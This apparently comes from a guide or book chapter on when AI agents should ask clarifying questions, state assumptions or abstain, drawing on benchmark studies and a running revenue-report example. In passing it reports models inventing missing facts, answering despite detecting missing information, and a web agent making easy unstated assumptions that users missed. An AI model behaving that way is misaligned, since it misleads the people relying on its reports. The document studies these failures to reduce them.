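The clearest result is for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where tasks take only 6 to 20 actions. An assistant that learned the goal a tenth of the way in did almost as well as one that had it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone if it learned the goal 30 percent of the way in, and by 70 percent learning it made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis" and the models defaulted to JSON, a format meant for programs. When the models were told halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of the three had to discard three to five actions.

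Late answers also waste work. On the office tasks of TheAgentCompany, when the answer arrived 10 percent of the way through a run, every action the assistant had already taken also appeared in runs that started with a complete request. When it arrived at 90 percent, about 22 percent of the earlier actions didn't appear in those runs. Gulati and colleagues treat the 22 percent as an upper limit on waste, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration. For example, an assistant that doesn't know which table holds the customer records learns something by listing the tables.

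### Where the claims go beyond the figures

The abstract states that asking for any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse for the assistant than never asking, but the table contradicts this. On SWE-Bench Pro, a constraint supplied 90 percent of the way through the task gave 0.68, against 0.56 without it, and supplying goals or inputs late was also better than never supplying them. In its discussion of constraints, the paper also rejects the idea that late answers do harm. Only inputs supplied at the end on MCP-Atlas gave a result well below the baseline, 0.25 against 0.33, a difference of about two cases.

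The claim that inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task should also be treated with caution. On MCP-Atlas, an input supplied 10 percent of the way through recovered a little over half of the performance lost without it. At 30 and 50 percent it recovered only about an eighth, and that gain, from 0.33 to 0.36, is less than one case in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, inputs were still useful at 90 percent. The loss from a delay evidently depends on the task as much as on the kind of detail.

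Many of the cells contain few cases. The fall for goals on MCP-Atlas, from 0.78 to 0.50, is a drop from 14 successes to 9 in 18 cases. The same benchmark has only five cases of missing context, so one case moves the score by 0.20. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence made the task fail, and only up to 30 percent of the way through.

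The case counts raise another doubt. With 36 requests and four models, MCP-Atlas should have 144 cases, but its rows (including context) add up to 74 because the paper drops any case with an incomplete run. With 18 requests and three models, SWE-Bench Pro should have 54 cases, but its rows add up to 88. Requests with two missing details were probably counted in two rows, although the paper says it assigned each request to only one row.

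The inserted messages may also have helped more than an ordinary answer would. When inputs were supplied at 10 percent, assistants solved every SWE-Bench Pro case, while those given the complete request from the start solved 83 percent. This could be chance, or assistants might pay more attention to a detail in a separate message than in a long request. The experiment is good evidence that goals are worth settling early in short tasks that use software tools, but it doesn't establish a point after which asking is useless.

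### When the models ask by themselves

In a second experiment, the three models could decide when to ask. Each completed 100 sessions on office tasks. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

GPT-5.2 often asked specific questions, such as "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?", which was nearly the question the finance manager needed to be asked. Sonnet asked broader ones, such as what format the user would like, yet it completed 11 percent of its sessions successfully, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.2. This shows that asking a well-phrased question doesn't guarantee that a model will finish the task. It doesn't show that asking less is better, because the two models differ in many other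 ways.

Gulati and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that no model asks within the best window. The case for an early window comes mainly from goals on MCP-Atlas, but these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal early made no measurable difference. They also report that GPT-5.2's average falls within the window for inputs. Still, it is hard to see why a model warned about missing information should first ask almost halfway through the work.

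### Picking the moment

An assistant doesn't know how long the task will be, so it can't time its question for the 10 percent mark, but it can look for the first action that depends on the answer. In the revenue report, this is the query that needs a start date. Opening the database and reading last quarter's report don't depend on the date, take little time and may settle the question. The assistant should do those first and, if the question is still open, ask just before it writes the query. OpenAI lets an assistant ask either immediately or after it has gathered information and sketched possible plans.

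The assistant may not discover the question of refunds until it opens the database, but it can still ask before it computes any totals.

Grouping questions saves interruptions but delays the first question. Suppose each interruption takes eight minutes of the manager's concentration, plus two minutes for every question in the message. Three separate questions take 30 minutes, and one message with all three takes 14. Holding the question about quarters until a second one turns up saves eight minutes. But if the assistant keeps working in the meantime on a date with a 30 percent chance of being wrong, each action that depends on the date loses an average of 2.4 minutes. By the fourth such action, the expected loss is greater than the time saved. A question that little other work depends on, such as the color of the charts, can wait all morning.

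### Going ahead without asking

OpenAI advises that instead of asking a trivial question, an assistant may do better to state an assumption the user can correct. In one of its examples, a developer asks for Python code to be converted to JavaScript and wants only code in the reply. OpenAI counts asking where the code will run as a violation. The assistant should choose Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript, and mention the choice in a comment at the top of the code, where the developer will be looking.

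An assistant needs some basis for guessing what a user means. When asked for the roster of "the Giants", it may answer for the San Francisco baseball team if it remembers that the user is a fan. OpenAI wants it to ask which team the user means if it has no such context, since a football team in New York and a baseball team in Japan share the name.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid making an assumption. If a user asks what to say to a nurse before a procedure, it can write "ask your nurse" without choosing "her" or "him". In the revenue report, a table with separate rows for April, May, June and July would contain the figures for both readings of Q2, and the assistant could print both totals beneath it. It shouldn't write the whole commentary twice, because the manager would have to read four pages when only two apply.

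When the assistant has to choose, it should make the choice easy to reverse. Correcting a start date typed into every query and chart might take four hours. If the assistant instead stores the date in one cell that everything else reads from, the correction might take twenty minutes, mostly to revise the commentary. With a 30 percent chance of error, the expected loss falls from 72 minutes to 6, which is less time than the question would take, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

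The assistant should also write down what it assumed, why, and which parts of the work depend on the assumption. The reason lets the manager judge the guess without repeating the search, and the list of dependent parts shows both of them what to redo if the guess is wrong. Suppose she never agreed on a scope that gives the dates. The record for her report might look like this:

| Assumption | Reason | What depends on it | How to change it |
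|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 means 1 May to 31 July | The annual report starts the accounting year on 1 February, and the last six quarterly reports used fiscal quarters | Every total, chart and comparison, and both pages of commentary | Edit the start date on the first sheet, rerun the queries and revise the commentary |
| Revenue means sales after refunds | Last quarter's report subtracted refunds | Every revenue figure, but not the number of orders | Switch to the gross sales column and rerun the queries |
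| The unaudited July figures are good enough for a draft | The audit will not finish before the 5 p.m. deadline | The July figure of $4.2 million and the quarterly total of $11.4 million | Replace the July rows when the audited figures arrive |
| Charts use last quarter's colors | The template gives none | Appearance only | Choose another theme |

The assistant should list the missing growth figure as a gap, not in this table, because it has made no guess about it. The question of whether to email the department heads should also stay out of the table, because the assistant can't assume it has permission.

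When there are many details to report, OpenAI asks for the key points at the top and a fuller record on request. The message to the manager could open with "This draft treats Q2 as May to July and subtracts refunds. July is unaudited." The chart colors can stay in the full record. The dates should also go in the report's title, "Q2 revenue, May to July", because the department heads will never see the assistant's message and any of them could then notice if the dates are wrong.

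Automatic checks won't reveal a wrong assumption if the work is otherwise sound. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, tested an agent that turns written engineering briefs into precise problems for design software. Such an agent can add a sensible-looking solid pad that nobody requested, which changes how much material the design may use. With geometry tools, the agent got 44 of 50 briefs right, up from 37, but it also delivered more wrong specifications as finished work. Those specifications passed the automatic checks, just as the sums in the bad revenue report were correct but covered the wrong months. When the agent could question a simulated source that had the right answers, it corrected the remaining errors, but it also asked many questions about briefs that were already complete.

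### The price of a 3 percent guess

With a 3 percent chance of a wrong quarter, and a date that isn't easy to change, a silent guess loses 7.2 minutes on average and a question takes 10. Stating the assumption adds a third possibility. Let it take the manager half a minute to read, and suppose that if the guess is wrong she notices early half the time, which cuts the loss from 240 minutes to 40. The expected loss is then

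$$0.5 + 0.03 \times (0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 240) = 4.7 \text{ minutes}$$

Stating the guess is better than both alternatives here. When the guess is stated, asking is better only if the chance of error is above about 6.8 percent, compared with 4.2 percent when it is unstated.

If she never notices a wrong date, stating the assumption loses her 7.7 minutes, slightly more than a silent guess would, because she also spends half a minute reading it. Stating it is better than guessing silently as long as she would catch a wrong date at least one time in twelve.

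Higher stakes can reverse the decision. If a wrong total would reach the department heads and waste twenty hours, even a 3 percent chance of that loses 36 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. It already needs her approval before it sends the email, so it can include the dates in that request, and confirming them takes her only a few extra seconds.

### Whether users notice

Research on this is sparse, and the experiments are small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three twelve-person studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of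 those users noticed. Only two participants noticed that it had assumed they lived outside Washington State.

The agent tended to assume whatever was easiest, without saying so. It assumed the user was a Washington resident when a children's museum showed all its prices on one page, but a non-resident when the aquarium required residents to tick a box. An assistant required to give a reason for each assumption would have struggled to defend both.

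In the second study, the researchers tried listing the assumptions in one of three summaries of finished work. Each participant saw one summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 65 percent of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions, and 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The summaries covered different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

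The third study compared the ordinary display with one that added requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence. Participants gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one. Those who caught an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, although with so few people this difference could be chance. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. One participant said that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the results had to be right.

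This is a problem for the advice to state assumptions, because a neat list can make a wrong report look careful. But the display also showed green ticks beside completed requirements, which may have raised confidence more than the assumptions did. Participants also judged tasks that the researchers had chosen, each with a fixed answer. A manager who knows her own company's accounting year would be much more likely to spot a wrong assumption about it. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, whereas a working assistant would first have to notice what it had assumed.

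After an assistant states an assumption, the user may still need to correct it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 15 people analyzed data with a chatbot. Of the 301 messages they sent, 36 corrected something the chatbot had assumed. The researchers then built two tools that displayed assumptions and let users edit them. In an experiment with 18 people, users felt more in control with these tools than with an ordinary chatbot and found mistakes easier to correct, but they didn't complete more tasks or finish faster.

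The assistant also has to apply the correction to everything that depends on the assumption. If the manager changes "May to July" to "April to June", the assistant should go through the list of dependent parts, rebuild each one and tell her that the total has changed from $11.4 million to $10.2 million. Rebuilding each part is safer than adjusting the existing version. Gulati and colleagues describe a budget task in which assistants learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they rescaled what they had already written.

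Neither group studied people who gave an assistant a task of their own, left it working for hours, and came back to a list of assumptions. Until someone does, the 50 percent in the calculation above is a guess, and an assistant shouldn't rely on it when the stakes are high.

### When nobody is there to answer

Suppose the assistant asks at nine which months Q2 covers, and the manager is in a meeting until noon. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask and, where it can, carry on with preliminary work while it waits. Q2 could mean April to June or May to July, so the assistant can extract all four months. It can also set up the template and search the archive for last year's ledger. If it leaves the totals, charts and commentary until last, it barely commits to either reading before the manager replies.

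By half past ten the assistant may have run out of such work. Suppose the rest takes three hours. If the report is due at five, the assistant should wait until noon for her answer, because it will still finish at three. If the report is due at two, waiting would make it late, so the assistant should build the fiscal version, keep the date in one cell, and put the question at the top of its message so that she can still answer it at noon.

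The assistant shouldn't treat her silence as permission to send the email. If it wrote "I'll send this at four unless you object" and heard nothing, it couldn't tell whether she agreed or hadn't read the message. It should prepare the email and leave it unsent. According to OpenAI, a request to confirm a sensitive action should make clear what information will go out, who will receive it, and whether anything about the recipient or the request looks wrong. Here, the assistant should mention that the July figures are unaudited and that one address on the list belongs to someone who left in June.

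The message also has to make sense to someone returning to the job. Most participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent ran, but many found its long record of steps hard to review afterwards. Two asked for questions to be grouped into one interruption. In the later studies, one participant wanted assumptions listed in order of importance, and two worried that a very short list meant something was missing. A line such as "no other assumptions affect the totals" would help address that worry, provided the assistant has checked.

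Several participants also wanted to return to the step where something went wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. The assistant can allow this by saving a copy of its work before each important assumption. If the manager comes back at three and says "calendar", the assistant can restart from the copy it made before computing the totals. If she hasn't come back by five, the shutdown timer stops the work, and she will find a draft with its dates in the title and an unsent email.

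## Declining to answer when confidence is too low

The growth line will be empty when the manager opens that draft, because neither a question nor a stated assumption could have filled it. To decide whether it is sure enough to fill a factual gap like this, the assistant needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a confidence threshold, the probability above which answering is better than abstaining. Calculating the threshold takes one line of algebra, but getting a trustworthy estimate is much harder.

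### Working out the threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, answering is worth $p - k(1-p)$ on average. This is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 3$, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Chow's rule for rejecting unclear characters follows the same logic.

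Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 3 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. An assistant has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 50 percent chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it gets 74 right and 26 wrong on average, and scores 74 − 78 = −4. If it answers only the 60, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong on average, and scores 54 − 18 = 36. Counting only right answers would favor answering everything, 74 to 54, which is why tests scored that way encourage guessing.

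The best policy depends on the penalty.

| Penalty $k$ | Threshold | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 60 | Answer none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 74 | 54 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −4 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −160 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 95% | −420 | −60 | 0 |

At a penalty of 19, even the 60 easier questions are too risky to answer. A growth figure could easily carry a penalty that high. If a right figure saves the manager ten minutes and a wrong one leaves her with three hours of corrections, the penalty $k$ is 18 and the threshold is about 95 percent. A wrong chart color might carry a penalty close to 0, so an assistant needs different thresholds for different parts of the same report.

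Scoring abstention as 0 assumes that an empty cell does no harm. If it does half as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for $k = 3$ falls to (3 − 0.5)/4, or 62.5 percent.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

The 36 points depend on the assistant knowing which questions are hard. Suppose it is overconfident and estimates that it has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of the 40 hard questions. That is above the threshold, so it answers them, expecting to gain 8 points, but it loses 40 and its score falls back to −4. Underconfidence also lowers the score. If the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance of being right on each of the other 60, it answers nothing and scores 0.

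Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 percent of the answers a well-calibrated assistant rates at 80 percent are correct. Calibration isn't enough by itself. An assistant that rated all 100 questions at 74 percent would be perfectly calibrated, because it gets 74 of them right, but it couldn't tell the 60 from the 40. With a threshold of 75 percent, it would answer none of the questions.

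An assistant can also be useful even if it is badly calibrated. If it rates the 60 at 99 percent and the 40 at 95 percent, both numbers are too high but the order is right. A developer who has graded a sample of its answers can set the cutoff at 97 percent and get the full 36 points.

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers all 100 questions and gets 26 wrong has a coverage of 100 percent and a selective risk of 26 percent. If it answers only 60 and gets 6 wrong, its coverage is 60 percent and its selective risk is 10 percent. Neither number means much alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with two imaginary models in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. The first answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while the second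 answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The first model answers only 0.05 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with 8 percent for the second, but it answers fewer than 5 percent correctly, compared with 72 percent.

With a penalty of 3, the bolder model scores 48 points per 100 questions and the cautious one about 5. The cautious model scores higher only if the penalty is above about 8.4. Even then, the bolder model might do as well or better if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage, adjusting one system's threshold until both answer the same number of questions.

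### Where confidence estimates come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of the chosen answer is the easiest estimate of confidence to compute, but it is usually too high. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected GPT-4o's probabilities with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant. The best constant was 4.1, which would turn 99 percent into about 75 percent in a choice between two options. The correction can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence, so it doesn't help when a model gives its wrong answers probabilities as high as those of its right ones. In free text, different wordings of the same answer, such as "$11.4 million" and "11.4m dollars",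 also split the probability between them.

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues had four models choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and found that these ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than corrected token probabilities. In a variant called P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct and reads the probability of "yes". In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of small open models, one model lost 0.89 points per question with a 75 percent threshold on raw P(True). Moon then used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into realistic probabilities. The score was still slightly negative with 100 such questions, slightly positive with 200, and not much better with 2,540. Correcting an estimate may therefore take only a few hundred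 marked answers, although the model still gained few points in this case.

Another approach is to have the model answer several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested this across three models and three sets of questions. When they withheld the answers with the least agreement, 85 percent of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 59 percent when they withheld those with the lowest token probabilities, so checking agreement discarded far fewer correct answers. However, the extra runs take time and money, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. For example, an assistant that habitually uses calendar quarters might give the same wrong Q2 total of $10.2 million in all ten runs.

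A developer with access to a model's internal activity can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use that activity to predict whether an answer is right. The probe has to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and refitted when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, but a refitted probe still distinguished right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as before.

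Probes can't find knowledge that a model doesn't have. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Kumaran and colleagues used internal activity to predict both kinds of confidence fairly well, but correctness only poorly. Given one right and one wrong answer, the internal signal would rank the right one higher about 59 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for corrected token probabilities and 50 percent for chance.

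### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

All of these estimates are rough, so a developer may want a limit on errors that holds even when the estimate is poor. Conformal prediction provides one by comparing each new question with questions whose answers are known.

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. Suppose there are 99.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the correct answer fitted the model's expectations. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
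3. Sort the scores and decide how often a miss is tolerable. For $n$ questions and a miss rate of $\alpha$, take the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 questions and a miss rate of 10 percent, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer that scores 0.80 or less, which here means every candidate with a probability of at least 20 percent.

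If the new question is like the other 99, the remaining answers include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time, because the new question's score is equally likely to have any of 100 ranks, and 90 of those are within the limit. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but the worse they are, the more answers remain.

Suppose the revenue assistant assigns a 70 percent probability to the accounting year starting in February, 25 percent to March and 5 percent to January. February and March both remain candidates, so the assistant should decline to choose between them and show the manager both. If February had 90 percent, it would be the only candidate left and the assistant could answer.

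The guarantee covers the whole list of candidates, which isn't quite what the manager needs. Suppose the method leaves a single candidate for 50 questions out of 100 and several for the rest. All ten permitted misses could fall among the 50, and then a fifth of the assistant's definite answers would be wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among definite answers instead. For each possible cutoff, their method counts how many answers in the calibration set (the questions with known answers) the system would give, and how many of those are wrong. It then adds a safety margin for luck. If $n$ answers pass the cutoff and a share $\hat{R}$ of them are wrong, the upper limit on the true error rate is

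$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of cutoffs considered and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The developer picks the loosest cutoff whose upper limit is within the target. Suppose the target error rate is 10 percent, $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Three of the ten cutoffs might look like this.

| Cutoff | Answers given | Wrong | Observed error | Upper limit |
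|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 24 | 3% | 8.8% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 9.1% |
| Loose | 1,200 | 72 | 6% | 10.7% |

The medium cutoff is the best of these that meets the target. The margin is large for small samples. If only 100 answers pass and all are right, the upper limit on the error rate is still 16 percent. An exact calculation, which Dong and Shinnou also offer, lowers it to about 5 percent.

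The proof requires the developer to fix the list of cutoffs beforehand and to widen the margin for each extra one. The algorithm printed in the paper instead takes its cutoffs from the calibration answers and leaves $K$, the number of cutoffs, out of the margin. In the example, leaving out $K$ would put the loose cutoff at 9.5 percent and approve it. A developer who copied the algorithm wouldn't have the guarantee the paper proves.

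Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning the calibration questions and the new ones could swap places without changing the statistics. A developer could easily break this assumption by calibrating the revenue assistant on routine quarters and then using it in the quarter after a merger. Moon tried a simpler threshold in a similar situation, setting it on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and applying it to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 75 percent, the system did worse than if it had always abstained. Setting the threshold on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the system abstain too often, but the threshold was still useful.

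Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. An overall rate of 10 percent could mean 4 percent on the four-fifths of answers about ordinary sales and 34 percent on the fifth about refunds. If the manager asks mostly about refunds, the guarantee is of little use to her.

### Questions that nobody could answer

The threshold rule treats every question as having an answer that the assistant may or may not know. *AbstentionBench* tests whether models notice that a question has no good answer as it stands. It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave the user's intention unclear or lack a necessary fact. For example, a dog owner asks how much medicine to use and gives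 the dose in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

The researchers, who work at Meta, tested 20 models. Their main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This share ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of Meta's Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

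Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most. In some cases the model made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

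The models' reasoning often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models detected missing information separately from how often they abstained. The models tested abstained on only 19 to 41 percent of questions with missing information. After training on such questions, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models detected the problem in 78 percent of cases but abstained in only 64 percent, so in at least 14 percent it detected the problem and answered anyway. Opus 4.6 did something similar on the database questions in HiL-Bench.

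All the models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test with 6,069 image-instruction pairs for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort increased. The six models in that test abstained 41 percent of the time when the object in the instruction wasn't there, but only 2.6 percent of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. An assistant asked to use the "Q2 sales" file faces the same ambiguity if it finds two files called that in the folder.

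*AbstentionBench* can't show whether a model responded in the most useful way, because it doesn't distinguish a clarifying question or a partial answer from "I don't know". The language model that graded the responses agreed with human judgments 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. A system prompt that described when not to answer made models abstain more often without making them decline many more answerable questions. This suggests that some failures to abstain come from models' assumptions about what the user expects. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem.

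### Whether confidence causes abstention

When a model abstains, it may be acting on low confidence or reacting to the style of the question. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to find out which. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 64 percent right. They then added a fifth option for declining and told the model to decline rather than make an error. This time GPT-4o answered 30 percent of the questions correctly and 13 percent incorrectly, and declined the other 57 percent. Its confidence in the original test was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty or wording.

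GPT-4o still used the option to decline poorly. It gave up 34 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, which improves its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 1.5. With a penalty of 3, it scores about −10, which is better than the −45 it scores without the option but worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its activity on questions where it strongly favored an answer over declining, and on others where it favored one only weakly. Adding or subtracting the difference between the two made Gemma act as if it were more or less confident. It declined 28 percent of questions when left alone, 66.5 percent with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7 percent with the strongest push toward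 high confidence.

This is good evidence that the internal signal drives abstention, but it is less clear that the signal represents confidence. The researchers selected it partly by how little the model favored the fifth option, declining to answer, so adding it may simply push the model away from that option. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of confidence includes the probability of the fifth option. Gemma declines when that probability is the highest, so part of the result follows from the definition. The signal was also only weakly related to accuracy. Gemma's answers were 59 percent accurate when it answered a third of the questions and 54 percent accurate when it answered 93 percent of them.

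In a final test, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. At a threshold of 46 percent, it declined about half the time when it was 80 percent confident. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80 percent of the questions at a threshold of 100 percent.

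### Whether models obey a stated scoring rule

If models act on something like confidence, a developer might hope to state the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide when to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining $t$. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. This is equivalent to a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so a $t$ of 0.75 matches the penalty of 3 used above.

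Moon tested the rule on 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each (frontier models are much larger). With $t$ at 0.75, all 12 did worse than if they had always abstained. The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the number in it. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 without it, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more.

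The models were discarding good answers, although the steady 91 percent could in theory be obedience if they rated nearly all their answers as more likely wrong than right. At a $t$ of 0.5, the models with the extra line answered 7 percent of the questions and gained about 5 points per 100 questions. Software that applied the threshold to corrected P(True) answered 46 percent, with 71 percent accuracy, and gained about 18 points. Moon corrected P(True) using the answers to the test questions, so a developer would probably see a smaller gain.

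In another experiment, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold $t$. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but even they barely changed how often they declined to give their own answers when $t$ rose.

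GPT-4o's response to instructed thresholds suggests that bigger models do better than these. Moon reports that in a test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold $t$ rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. A developer who needs a particular error rate should therefore apply the threshold in software outside the model, just as a platform enforces the tool and spending limits in a scope. This requires answers from the kind of work the assistant does, marked right or wrong.

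### Current figures

The most up-to-date public comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so its penalty is 1 and its confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and a net score of 46.

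By these numbers, Fable gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 69 percent. Carbon gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. A user who can check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable, but Carbon looks much safer for figures that go straight into a report.

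A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In September 2026, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that wasn't among the top scorers. The best large models have improved. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero at the time. The questions have changed since, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

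Progress hasn't been steady from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience but answered more often when it was uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), reports that the earlier Mythos Preview was right on 60.1 percent of a set of hard questions and unsure on 12.9 percent. It was wrong on the other 27 percent, so with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer it would have scored −21.

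OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on real conversations in which users had complained about made-up facts. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, reports that the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that it also makes many more claims, so a reply has more chances to contain an error.

Anthropic's tests, at least, don't allow searching. The revenue assistant can open a ledger, so its accuracy should be higher than these figures, and guessing is harder to justify.

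### What to put in place of the answer

If an assistant writes only "I don't know", the manager has to start again. It helps her more by saying what is unknown, what it tried and what would settle the question. Suppose the assistant finds last year's Q2 report, which gives a total but doesn't explain it. It might write: "I haven't filled in growth because I can't compare last year's revenue with this year's. Last year's report gives $12.1 million, and I can't tell whether that is before or after refunds. The sales database and the finance archive have no records behind that figure. Last year's ledger for May to July would settle it."

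When the assistant lists the places it searched, the manager doesn't have to search them again, and she may notice one that it missed. Naming the ledger also gives her a specific request to forward to a colleague.

The assistant can often support a weaker claim than the one requested. If the $12.1 million is after refunds, revenue fell by about 6 percent. If it is before refunds, and refunds were 4 percent of sales, revenue fell by about 2 percent. An exact figure doesn't meet a 95 percent confidence threshold, but "revenue probably fell" might, and that is enough to stop someone from writing that sales grew. The assistant should give a percentage for its own confidence only if its developer has checked that such percentages are accurate, because otherwise the percentage is unsupported.

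The assistant should also put the abstention where people will see it. In Moon's tests, about 13 percent of replies declined in the first sentence, while another 8 percent declined only further down or less directly. A manager who skims could mistake one of these later or less direct refusals for an answer. In the report, the growth cell should read "not available", because an empty cell can look like an oversight and some spreadsheet formulas would treat it as zero growth.

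## Managing doubt over many steps

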